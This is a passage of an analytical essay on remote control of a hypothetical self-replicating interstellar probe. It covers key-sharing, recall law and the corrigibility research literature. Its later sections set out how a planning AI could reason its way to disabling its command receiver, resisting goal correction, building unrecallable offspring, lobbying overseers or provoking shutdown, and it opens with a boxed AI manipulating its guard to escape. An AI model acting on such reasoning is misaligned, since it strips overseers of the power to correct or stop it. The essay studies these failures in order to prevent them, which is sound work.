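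Hippke and Learned then imagine a message containing an artificial intelligence, which its recipients run on an isolated computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The system offers a cure for cancer and asks for slightly more computing power in return. Later it offers to cure a guard's dying daughter. They argue that if the chance of escape is above zero in every period, the system will eventually get out. They conclude that recipients must either destroy a complex message or accept the risk. However, Hippke and Learned consider the risk very small and strongly encourage people to read such a message.

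The argument about eventual escape holds only if people keep the system running and its chance of escape doesn't shrink towards zero. At a constant 1% chance a year, escape is 63% likely within a century, but a one-day experiment carries far less risk. The broader point, that nobody can inspect an arbitrary program and be certain it is safe to run, is harder to answer.

A command receiver can ignore everything outside a small fixed format, such as 16 bytes for the recipient, number, date and action, followed by a signature. If the action is a single byte, it can only select one of up to 256 actions that the designers defined before launch, and there is no room for an argument. Because the receiver doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs, unpack files or interpret language, engineers can make its own program short enough to test thoroughly. This design is consistent with Hippke and Learned's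 case, which makes an exception for messages simple enough to examine without running them.

The fixed format can't cover software corrections, because each one is a new program that Heron will have to run. A valid signature shows that the sender had the right key, but not that the program is harmless, so a thief with the key could send any program. Designers could limit this danger by using separate keys for fixed orders and new software.

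The command receiver also can't control what the rest of the probe observes. A "Philosopher" probe is supposed to investigate surprises, and it might find an alien transmission or an inscription on a moon. It could study them on a computer with no connection to its engine, factory or command receiver. But the probe's own intelligence would have to read the results, so it would be in the same position as Hippke and Learned's guard.

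## Who may order a recall, and how that power can be stolen

A key that lets its rightful holder stop every probe lets a thief do the same. The agency could remove this danger by launching Heron without a receiver, but then nobody could recall it. The designers of nuclear missiles faced the same choice and left the receiver out.

### Why nuclear missiles have no recall

Under a Cold War arrangement called positive control, American bombers could take off on a warning but would turn back unless they received a further order to attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that this could not work for intercontinental missiles because nobody could call them back after launch.

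A missile can't turn round, but its owners could in principle blow it up in flight. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a range safety officer can set off by radio if the missile leaves its course. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, an officer used such a system to destroy its boosters. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, report that the US Strategic Air Command refused to fit these devices to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in flight. They add that the United States still can't recall or disarm a missile that it has launched.

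The same device makes sense on a test range because a false signal there wastes one test missile, while in a war it could leave a country without any deterrent.

The physicist Sherman Frankel thought the danger was manageable. A 1971 agreement already obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to destroy or disarm a missile launched by accident. Yet *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) found no sign that the US government had built, or even officially studied, a way to do it. Frankel proposed that satellites and radars detect each launch and a control centre decide whether anyone had authorized it. If nobody had, a satellite would relay a destruct code to the warhead. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter would be enough. The target country also had to see the warhead explode, because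 it might still retaliate if the weapon were quietly disarmed.

Frankel proposed several protections to answer the objection that an enemy might obtain the codes and use them against an authorized attack. Each code would be a random 32-bit number, one of about four billion possibilities, and the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 guesses, an enemy's chance of success would be about one in 43 million. The military would change the codes regularly and store them in groups at separate sites, so that a spy at one site could affect only part of the arsenal. It could also split a code among several sites, so that using it would require pieces from a minimum number of them.

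His last layer was a "disable code". Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send this code to switch off the destruct mechanism permanently, making any stolen destruct codes useless. But a rogue commander who stole the disable code could make an unauthorized missile unstoppable, so Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command. The agency could use the same method to close Heron's recall channel once it was sure of the mission, but a thief with the disable code could close it sooner.

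Former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices again in 2001, according to Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*. Allen and Levin want an abort link on Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's land-based missiles. They argue that engineers can now secure a radio channel far better than when the policy began, and that crews could load the codes just before launch.

Fresh codes suit a missile that flies for half an hour, but Heron's codes must stay secret for a century. Frankel's limit on attempts would also work badly on a probe that listens for years, because a forger could deliberately use up the attempts and lock out the legitimate controllers. A 256-bit code is too long to guess, so the probe doesn't need to limit attempts.

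A recall system can also tempt people to launch too soon. Frankel noted that one for nuclear weapons would give leaders who fired on a warning of attack about 20 more minutes to check whether the warning was real. He acknowledged the worry that a president might use it to "play chicken", though he thought this unrealistic. An agency that could recall Heron might likewise launch it with less testing.

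### Dividing the key among nine people

A threshold signature lets a group share the power to sign, so that no single thief, traitor or accident settles the matter. One way to build it starts by hiding the secret key k in a random curve:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ (mod p)

Each of nine holders receives one point on the curve, called a share. Any five points determine the curve, and so the key, while four points fit every possible key equally well. To sign an order, five holders each use their share to make a partial signature. The five parts combine into one signature without anyone having to assemble the secret key, and Heron checks that signature with a single public key.

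Suppose that over the whole mission a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each share, and each holder has a 20% chance of losing theirs. If these events are independent, the chance that at least five of the nine occur is

P = Σ C(9,j) qʲ(1−q)⁹⁻ʲ, for j from 5 to 9

where C(9,j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of nine. With q = 0.05, this gives a 0.003% chance that a thief can forge an order. The formula also covers loss, because losing five shares leaves only four. With q = 0.2, there is a 2% chance that nobody can give an order at all.

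| Shares needed | A thief can forge an order | Nobody can give an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 of 9 | 37% | 0.00005% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.000003% | 26% |

Requiring five of nine keys makes both forgery and loss of control less likely than relying on a single key. A higher threshold makes forgery even less likely, but requiring seven of the nine would give the agency about a one in four chance of losing control of Heron.

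Stolen shares accumulate over a long mission. If the 5% risk applied to each century and the holders kept the same shares for five centuries, the risk for each share would rise to 23% and the chance of a forged order to about 3%. The holders can prevent this by periodically replacing their shares with new ones from a different random curve that hides the same key. They erase the old shares, so a thief has to collect five between renewals. If they did this every century, the chance of a forgery over five centuries would be about 0.02%. The public key stays the same, so they don't have to send Heron anything.

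Hash-based signatures rely on the fewest assumptions, but their keys are hard to divide. Heron could instead store nine ordinary public keys and require signatures from any five of the key holders. Sending five ML-DSA-44 signatures over the 120-bit-a-second link would take 13 minutes, while sending one would take less than three. Replacing a key holder would also require sending Heron a new public key.

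### What a coup does to the arithmetic

In August 1991, plotters who included the Soviet defence minister held President Gorbachev at his holiday home and tried to take over the government. They also cut off his communications, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorize a nuclear launch. An event like this can give one group many keys at once, which the calculation above doesn't allow for.

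Even a 1% chance that a coup gives one group all nine shares would raise the chance of a forged order about 300-fold, from 0.003% to about 1%. The threshold's protection would then depend entirely on the stability of one government.

The agency could place three holders in each of three countries. A coup in one country would then give the plotters three shares, and they would have about a 3% chance of stealing the two more they need from the other six holders. If each country has an independent 1% chance of a coup, the overall risk of forgery falls from about 1% to about 0.13%, which is still around 40 times the risk from independent thefts alone.

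Placing the nine key holders in different countries doesn't protect against every weakness they share. They might all buy the same brand of secure computer, with the same flaw. The same faked evidence might also convince five honest holders to sign a harmful order, without anyone stealing a key.

### Who counts as home after centuries

A valid signature proves that enough shares were used, but not that their holders had the right to use them. American nuclear command has the same limit. If the president's code matches, officers take it as proof that the order comes from the president or the next surviving successor, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks. Senior officials may not need a code. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes a "cabal" of such officials, led by Henry Kissinger, the defence secretary and others, that ordered US forces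 to a higher state of alert.

Frankel held that, at the top, the power to destroy a missile belongs to whoever may order a launch. If leaders legally delegate the power to launch, they must delegate the power to destroy with it. A self-replicating probe has received the power to launch, so by this reasoning Heron should be able to recall its own offspring, as in Barlow's family tree. Frankel also wanted separate people to operate the launch and destruct systems wherever neither group was authorized to make the decision. Heron's designers could do the same by keeping its factory's computer separate from the transmitter that recalls offspring.

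Institutions on Earth rarely last as long as an interstellar mission. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra expects such missions to need unprecedented strategies for passing management and expertise between generations. When one state peacefully succeeds another, the holders can transfer their authority by issuing new shares to their successors. Heron's public key stays the same, so the probe needs no update.

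Control is harder to secure when the probe's home government or agency splits. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had strategic missiles on their territory, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. When Heron's agency split, its two successors each had a copy of the key, and they sent contradictory orders. Suppose instead that nine people each hold a share of the key and five must sign. Any two groups of five have at least one member in common, so the two sides can't both send valid orders unless someone signs for both. But if the holders divide five to four, the larger side gains complete control and can issue new shares that exclude the smaller. If one holder dies and the rest divide four to four, neither side can command Heron.

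The threshold offers no protection if a hostile party seizes home and forces the holders to sign. Heron would receive a validly signed order from the usual transmitter. A holder who saw the attackers coming could first send a warning, perhaps telling Heron to stop trusting the current key, and the attackers' order couldn't overtake it. But if one holder could send that warning alone, a frightened or disloyal holder could cut Heron off from home, so the designers would have to set a threshold for warnings too.

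The holders could also agree on a hidden mark, such as one particular number in a field that normally holds a random one, and have Heron ignore any order that carries it. A captor who forced them to sign could check that the signature was valid but might not recognize the mark. If Heron were at its target, it would be so far away that the captor would wait 20 years for a reply showing whether the order had worked. The mark would fail if any of the holders revealed it, and a disloyal holder could secretly use it to spoil a genuine recall.

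Heron could also judge for itself who had the right to command it, perhaps by following news broadcasts from home. It might detect some coups this way, but anyone who controlled the broadcasts could mislead it, and the rightful controller would have to persuade the probe to obey each recall.

### What space law requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers interstellar space as well as the Solar System, according to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023). Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (quoted in Space Studies Institute, *SPS International Agreements*).

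Nobody has settled what continuing supervision means for a flight that lasts a century. Haqq-Misra notes that a private agency might use technology that few governments have, and expects the first long missions to establish the practice. A government might reasonably refuse to authorize a probe that couldn't receive orders, because it couldn't supervise the probe after launch. But supervision might also mean only reading the probe's reports, and the article doesn't mention recall.

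Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, and being in space doesn't change who owns it. A state could keep legal jurisdiction over Heron long after losing the last key that Heron accepts, and a thief with five shares could control Heron without any legal right to do so.

The treaty applies less clearly to Heron's offspring. Its ownership rule covers objects "constructed on a celestial body", so a probe that Heron built on an asteroid would arguably belong to Heron's owner. But jurisdiction depends on a state's registry, and the state might not learn that the probe existed until ten years after Heron built it. The treaty also forbids states from claiming territory in space, so the agency would own the probe but not the asteroid.

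More than one state can have a claim on a probe. If a company based in one country launches from another, Article VI makes the company's own state supervise it, which includes a duty to stop a dangerous probe, but Article VII makes the launching state liable for any damage. Haqq-Misra compares joint missions with the International Space Station, where five nations own modules and each nation's law applies in its own. That arrangement would be awkward for a recall, which has to stop the whole probe.

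The agency and its partners could settle these claims before launch by deciding who gets the nine shares. A world authority seems an unlikely holder. Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis is that spacefaring states will resist any new body with power over them, as the United States and others did when they stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it created an authority to govern the seabed. He also notes that states can leave or ignore treaties they have joined, so a treaty that names the rightful controller can't guarantee that its members will still recognize that controller in year 60.

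### When two stations give opposite orders

Suppose home has a second command station, B, ten light-years from the first, A. On the same day, A orders all probes to stop building and B orders them to continue. One probe lies between the stations, two light-years from A and eight from B. It receives "stop" after two years and "continue" after eight. Another probe, two light-years from B, receives the orders in the opposite sequence. If each obeys the latest order to arrive, the probe near A ends up building and the one near B ends up idle.

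Stations A and B both learn of the disagreement after ten years. If each then adopts the other's view, the probes again receive opposite orders.

Sequence numbers can make the problem worse. If the stations share one counter, two of them may each give an order the number 57, and a probe that has accepted one order will reject the other as a repeat. Each station therefore needs its own counter.

Probes could instead obey whichever order has the later date, with ties going to A. Every probe that received both orders would then eventually follow the same one. The dates must all use home's calendar, because a moving probe's own measure of time may put the orders in a different sequence. If B sends its order a year after A, a probe flying from A toward B at more than a tenth of the speed of light will calculate that B acted first. The later order may still be the less informed one, since neither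 station knew of the other's decision, and a dishonest station could always win by putting a false date on its order.

The table compares three other rules. The second column assumes that B finds a fault in a probe two light-years from B, on the side away from A.

| Rule | Time for B to have the probe stopped | What a thief can do with B's key | If A is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A gives orders | 22 years | Nothing | Nobody can give orders |
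| Either can stop, both must agree to restart | 2 years | Stop every probe | B can stop probes but not restart them |
| Both must agree to every order | 22 years | Nothing | Nobody can give orders |

With a single issuer, orders can't conflict, but B's report has to travel 10 light-years to A, and A's order then has to travel 12 light-years to the probe. A quorum, here both stations, causes the same delay and lets either station block a recall by doing nothing. If there were a third station and any two could order a recall, the system could survive the loss of one, but the remaining two would still need years to agree.

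When "stop" outranks "continue", the result no longer depends on which order arrives first. A probe that has received a stop order stays stopped until both stations cancel that order, and the cancellation must name the order it cancels. If both signals travel directly at the speed of light, the cancellation can't arrive before the stop order, because B must hear about the stop order before cancelling it. The cancellation can arrive first if the probe's receiver was off or a relay delayed the stop order, so the probe should store the cancellation and apply it if the stop order arrives later.

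This rule does little harm when the sender is mistaken, but it lets a thief with one key halt every probe. Requiring several keys can reduce that risk. If any three of nine holders could stop the probes and any five could restart them, the chance of a forged stop would be 0.8% on the earlier assumptions, and the chance that nobody could stop them would be 0.03%. If at least three holders lived near B, they could also stop the probes without waiting for A. But the order must mean "stop building", because a probe that shut down while braking would coast on into the target system.

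### Whether anyone should control the expansion

All these schemes assume that somebody at home should be able to stop probes that may be centuries away. Hanson expects the people in power to want this very much. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he observes that human organizations have kept growing in size and scope, and he thinks a strong world government is likely within a few centuries. Such a government might limit population, manage economic competition and keep people's values from drifting. Independent colonies could undo all these policies and would also lower the status of its leaders.

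The authorities would therefore either ban distant settlement or try to control it tightly. Hanson thinks control would be very hard. Colonists would wait years for approval of each decision, and couldn't take part in government as equals without slowing it for everyone. If a single colony escaped control and kept expanding, it could undo the success of controlling all the others. He concludes that the authorities might prefer a ban, and predicts a long conflict between them and rebels who want to leave. One of his readers doubted that a governor, even one with a garrison, would keep obeying a capital 25 light-years away, since replacements would take generations to arrive.

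Some writers think the danger of independent colonies justifies strong control. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that if many civilizations act independently for long enough, one of them will almost certainly cause a disaster that destroys the galaxy. It suggests that effective government may be needed before anyone leaves. If each of 7,400 settled systems had a one in 10,000 chance of starting such a disaster in a given millennium, the chance of at least one disaster in that millennium would be 52%. The one in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether such disasters are physically possible.

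Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) raises the same fear and adds that a cruel civilization could cause suffering on an enormous scale. It proposes sending an artificial overseer with each probe to enforce a few rules on the spot. The overseers would accept new rules from "legitimate authorities", which leaves open who may sign them. Forethought warns that rogue actors could alter rules that are too easy to update, while rules that are too hard to update could block moral progress. It would not trust any present government with this power, and would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the overseers could enforce nothing beyond those rules.

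Critics of central control doubt that it could work or that settlers would need it. An essay in Nautilus compares a cosmic government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery, and asks what citizens would gain from it. *Celestial Anarchy* argues that people on Earth have often enforced property rights without a state, and that businesses in space could do so too. That argument is about commerce, and private enforcement wouldn't help much against somebody willing to destroy the galaxy.

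Much of this disagreement depends on how fast the harm would spread. If a mistake in one system harms only that system, a bad order from the centre could do more damage than any single colony could, because it would reach every colony. If a disaster spreads at the speed of light, no order can overtake it, so remote control is useless once it has begun. A recall channel is most valuable against harm that spreads slowly, such as a front of self-replicating probes moving at 0.009c, which a radio message can easily overtake.

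A government that doubted its power over distant settlers might avoid founding settlements at all. It could instead send machines to mine other systems and ship the materials home, where it would still control their use. But fast shipping would waste a great deal of energy. Accelerating a kilogram of hydrogen to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 70% of the energy that the same kilogram would release by fusion, even with a perfect engine, and the cargo still has to brake. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the energy needed falls to under 1%, but a shipment from ten light-years away takes 1,000 years. The government would also have less reason to choose mining if it could reliably fix a settlement's values in advance, since it would then have less need to govern the settlers.

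Mining other star systems on a large scale would require machines that build more machines, and a government would need to be able to recall those too. If there were no settlers, the government would have no rival government to negotiate with, but a thief with its command keys could redirect the whole fleet. Even if the keys stayed safe, the cargo would come home only if the machines kept following the government's commands.

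## Whether the probe will obey

A probe can receive a genuine order from its rightful controller in time and still not obey it. Whether this can happen depends on how the probe chooses its actions. The Voyagers' computers run the stored routine that matches each command. They can fail, but they can't anticipate a command or compare the outcomes of obeying and disobeying it. An order to leave Heron's engine off would work the same way if a fixed circuit connected the command receiver directly to the engine valve.

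Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the concept behind the sixth condition in *Corrigibility*. They consider it straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button, but difficult once the agent can consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, persuading its programmers to leave the button alone, or building new agents that have no button. Holtman (2020) makes a similar distinction in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. An emergency switch works on a self-driving car if nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people away from it. The problem becomes hard when an agent can keep making new tools without limit.

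A self-replicating probe carries a factory, so it is one of the hard cases. Designers could avoid the problem by leaving out the planner, but Heron will probably need one to work in a system that nobody has seen up close.

### Why a planner might switch off its receiver

Suppose Heron picks whichever plan it expects to lead to the most surveyed star systems, including those that its offspring survey. The argument that it will resist a recall has four premises:

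1. Heron and its offspring will survey fewer systems if it obeys a recall.
2. Heron can foresee that home may send one.
3. Heron can act beforehand to make a recall less likely to take effect.
4. That action costs fewer systems than it saves.

If all four hold, resistance is simply the plan with the highest score. Nobody has to program an instinct for survival.

Say Heron expects to survey 100 systems if nobody stops it and none if home recalls it, and puts the chance of a recall at 5%. With its receiver on, it expects to survey 95. Turning the receiver off removes the risk of a recall but cuts off useful advice. If the advice is worth two systems, turning the receiver off leaves an expected 98, so Heron does it. If the advice is worth ten, turning it off leaves only 90, so Heron keeps the receiver on. Heron would do better still by listening to the advice and ignoring any recall.

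The same reasoning applies to a correction that changes Heron's goal. Suppose its makers meant it to survey only lifeless systems and send an update to correct its goal. Heron may understand perfectly what they meant, but it scores the update by its present goal, and the update would make it survey fewer systems. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which collects arguments by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares such a change to a pill that would make a person want to commit murder. Most people would refuse the pill, even though they would be content with their new desires after taking it.

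The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument proves less than its supporters claim. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), he points out that an agent may have many goals. Staying switched on may help with one of them without helping with the whole set, particularly if the set includes respect for what people want. If Heron gave enough weight to its controllers' wishes, obeying a recall could score higher than surveying another hundred systems. Thorstad is mainly concerned with agents that might cause a catastrophe, and he adds that a catastrophe would defeat many of an agent's possible goals.

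This moves the question to what goals the probe will have. Its designers would probably train the planner, and they can train it only in situations they can set up near home. Thorstad describes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about what may happen elsewhere. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Any such goal that favours shutdown in some new situation can be altered by swapping the value of being shut down with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training just as well, but it favours staying on, as long as the agent cares enough about the distant future. If there are nine such states, only about one goal in ten favours shutdown.

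Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because modern AI systems learn general features of situations. In his example, a model that leaves other people's garden snakes alone will probably do the same with an albino snake. His reply is persuasive when the new situation resembles the old ones. Heron's designers could rehearse recalls on Earth, but not one that arrives after 60 years of flight, from people who were not alive at launch.

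### Five requirements, and the one about copies

To study the problem, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with two scoring rules. One, U_N, covers its normal work, and the other, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. They looked for a way to combine the two into a single rule that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when its programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
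3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause somebody else to.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The fourth requirement matters most for a self-replicating probe. After ten doublings, Heron is one of 1,024 machines, and an order that stops only Heron leaves 99.9% of them working.

Soares and colleagues' wider definition also requires a corrigible agent not to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and to repair any safety measure that breaks or at least report the damage. A corrigible Heron would therefore tell home about a failing receiver.

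Soares and colleagues doubt that subtracting points for bad behaviour would work, because the agent would still have a reason to look for something harmful that the penalty doesn't cover. If Heron lost points for turning off its receiver, it could leave the receiver on and let dust build up on the lens. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would prefer an agent that never has an incentive to behave badly.

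### Compensating a probe for being stopped

The simplest combination uses U_N if no order comes and U_S if one does. It works only if continuing and shutting down are worth the same to Heron. If continuing is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 50, Heron has a reason to prevent a recall. If shutting down is worth 200 instead, it has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by sending home frightening reports.

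Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson chose the second imbalance in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). Their agent has shutdown as its goal, so if it escapes human control it switches itself off instead of doing harm. They consider the danger of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do. But on a probe, the agent controls nearly all the hardware and nobody is nearby to stop it from shutting down, so it might well end the mission soon after launch.

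Even if designers make a probe value obeying a recall exactly as much as continuing its mission, the two values won't stay matched. Finding a rich asteroid makes continuing worth more, and a broken drill makes it worth less. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes a rule that keeps adjusting the values so they stay equal. Its example is a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, even if it planned to turn against people.

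In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent first takes an action, a, and then learns whether an order has come. Its score is

U = U_N, if no order comes

U = U_S + f(a), if an order comes

f(a) = E[U_N | no order, a] − E[U_S | order, a]

E stands for expected value. The term f(a) offsets whatever the agent expects to lose or gain by being stopped, so its total expected score is the same whether or not the order comes. The agent therefore won't give up any of its normal goal to make the order more or less likely.

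The compensation also removes any reason for Heron to build obedient offspring. Suppose Heron can either build its offspring with command receivers or save a little time by leaving them out. Offspring without receivers would ignore a recall, which the shutdown rule scores very badly.

| Offspring | Score if no order comes | Shutdown score if one comes | Compensation, f(a) | Total if an order comes |
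|---|---|---|---|---|
| With receivers | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without receivers | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

Heron leaves the receivers out. The result would be the same if the shutdown score were minus a million, because the compensation would grow to match it. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't accept even the smallest loss to keep its successors obedient. Armstrong had already warned that indifference would need great care in an AI that improves itself. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, part of the goal of this research is an agent that wants to preserve its switch. The formula does not achieve that part.

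A second problem is that, before any order comes, the agent chooses as if it were certain that none will. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, and because the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, it values this plan at 10. Heron might likewise arrange to have itself recalled whenever its target system turned out to be poor in metals.

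An agent that plans as if no order will come also has no reason to prepare for one. Heron would spend its reserve of steering propellant on any small gain, and might have none left by the time home ordered it to fly past.

Soares and colleagues note that an agent required to make its successors obedient "at all costs" might also use up valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down.

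### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to want the order. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person's decision is useful to the robot because it is evidence of whether the action is good.

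Suppose Heron is considering whether to mine a moon. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this is worth +10 to its controllers, and a 20% chance that it would destroy something they value and is worth −100. Its options have these expected values:

- Mine without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12
- Shut down: 0
- Ask a controller who always decides correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking is worth 20 more than acting alone because it avoids that much expected harm, and 8 more than shutting down because it keeps that much expected benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

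Controllers make mistakes, and thieves forge answers. If the answer is wrong with probability e, Heron loses the benefit of some good actions and carries out some bad ones, so asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 100 × e = 8 − 28e

This falls below zero when e is greater than about 0.29. Heron then does better to shut down than to ask.

An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking. If Heron is sure that mining is worth +10, it expects a perfect controller always to agree and an imperfect one sometimes to stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the child has poor judgement. A confident probe could likewise come to see its controllers as too unreliable to be allowed to stop it.

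Heron doesn't have to be certain to prefer acting alone. If it thinks mining has a 99% chance of being good, acting alone is worth 8.9 and asking a perfect controller is worth 9.9. Asking is better only if fewer than about 9% of the controller's answers are wrong.

A recall that Heron did not request is also evidence about whether mining is good. Suppose its controllers send one in 90% of the cases where mining would be bad and, by mistake, in 10% of the cases where it would be good. If a probe starts out 80% confident that mining is good, the recall lowers its confidence to 31%, and it stops. If it starts out 99% confident, its confidence falls only to 92%. The expected value of mining is then still slightly positive, so the probe ignores the recall. Designers can't solve this by making the probe as uncertain as possible, because a probe with no idea what its controllers want would be useless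 to them.

### What a twenty-year answer does to the game

The original game has no delay. At ten light-years, Heron waits 20 years for an answer, and the wait weakens its reason to ask in several ways.

Waiting for an answer may also make asking less worthwhile. In the 99% example, asking a perfect controller is worth 9.9, while acting alone is worth 8.9. If the benefits of mining shrink by more than about half a per cent for each year of delay, the 20-year wait removes the advantage of asking. At the same yearly rate, the loss would be negligible for Voyager 1, where an answer takes two days. Home's information will also be out of date, so more of its answers will be wrong.

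The probe can also learn on its own while it waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the person being the robot's only source of information about what is good. If there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable its off switch and study them before deciding. Heron could survey the moon for 20 years. If its survey were wrong 5% of the time and home's answers 10% of the time, relying on the survey would be worth 6.6 and relying on home 5.2.

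An agent that is uncertain about its goal can also treat the wrong part of it as fixed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must give people as much inner satisfaction as possible but isn't sure what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, a probe unsure which planets its makers want to protect may accept a list of them and still reject an order to stop surveying altogether.

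### Four later proposals

Holtman claims to have met all five requirements with a safety layer that fits any agent that maximizes a score. In his example, an agent running a car factory earns 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one afterward. An electric car always earns 1. The agent can also divert a tenth of its output to lobbying the public to press the button later. In simulation, an agent without the safety layer lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and in the runs where lobbying was most effective, the public never pressed the button.

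The lobbying stopped when an electric car earned exactly 2 points after the press. Holtman builds on Armstrong's method by having the agent calculate the right balance at the time of the press, so designers don't have to guess it years ahead. He says that his layer, unlike the version Soares and colleagues analysed, also gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's main parts. His proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", which excludes those where something is strong enough to break the safety features. He later described a case in which an agent met every requirement and was still less corrigible than people would want. The car example matters for Heron because people at home decide whether to send a recall by reading the probe's reports, which gives it plenty of opportunity to lobby.

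The philosopher Elliott Thornley started from a theorem about why ordinary preferences cause trouble. Thorstad restates it with six assumptions, most of them standard rules of consistent choice. One less usual assumption is that the agent cares about outcomes but not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Such an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with it.

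Thornley's solution is an agent that has no preference between lives of different lengths. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If Heron were indifferent between stopping in year 67 and running until year 200, the promise of surveying one more system would make it prefer the longer life. Thornley's agent would still have no preference after that bonus was added, although it would prefer the better of two lives that both ended in year 67.

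Thornley and his colleagues have trained small agents this way in grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They measure neutrality as

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the chance that the agent brings about a game of length l. With two possible lengths, the measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half of the time and 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time. The agents learned to be nearly neutral and still collected almost as many coins as possible in the time they had.

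Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can give up a lot, since it will choose the shorter game half of the time even when the longer one offers far more coins. This could be a severe problem for Heron, which must keep itself working for a century. If neutral, it might skip a repair that would extend its life from 40 years to 200. Neutrality also wouldn't stop Heron from preferring, among lives of equal length, those in which it leaves more copies running after it stops, unless the designers count the copies' lives too.

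Thorstad also questions the theorem itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request would be evidence that something might be wrong, and an agent that cared about people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent to having blocked one. This is a good answer if the agent has already heard the request. But Heron has to decide whether to keep its receiver working long before any recall arrives, and a probe that would obey any recall it heard may still prefer not to hear one.

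Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has suggested making corrigibility the agent's only goal. In the other designs, an agent has a task and must also accept correction, so the two can conflict. An agent with no other goal would have no reason to resist correction, and one that was only roughly corrigible might help its makers find and fix its remaining faults. This would be slow over interstellar distances. At ten light-years, each exchange with home would take 20 years. If each exchange halved the faults, ten would reduce them by a factor of about 1,000, but would take 200 years. Harms does not have a finished definition of corrigibility, and his attempt at one is titled "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility".

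The strongest claim comes from the computer scientist Aran Nayebi. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop, announces the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. He first proves that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements in every situation of a certain kind. His own agent has five separate scores, ranked in this order:

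1. Waiting for human approval
2. Keeping the off switch usable
3. Telling the truth
4. Avoiding side effects that are hard to reverse
5. Doing its task well

The task score has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. Nayebi extends the result to agents that act many times and create other agents. He also proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly or plans imperfectly.

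The proof would be hard to apply to Heron. In the one-step version, the best policy is to wait for approval whenever the agent can, and Heron would wait 20 years each time. Its designers would have to decide which actions need approval, and the guarantee wouldn't cover any action they exempted. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people also assumes a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever the available information makes stopping the better choice. People at home can't react that way to a probe whose news reaches them ten years late.

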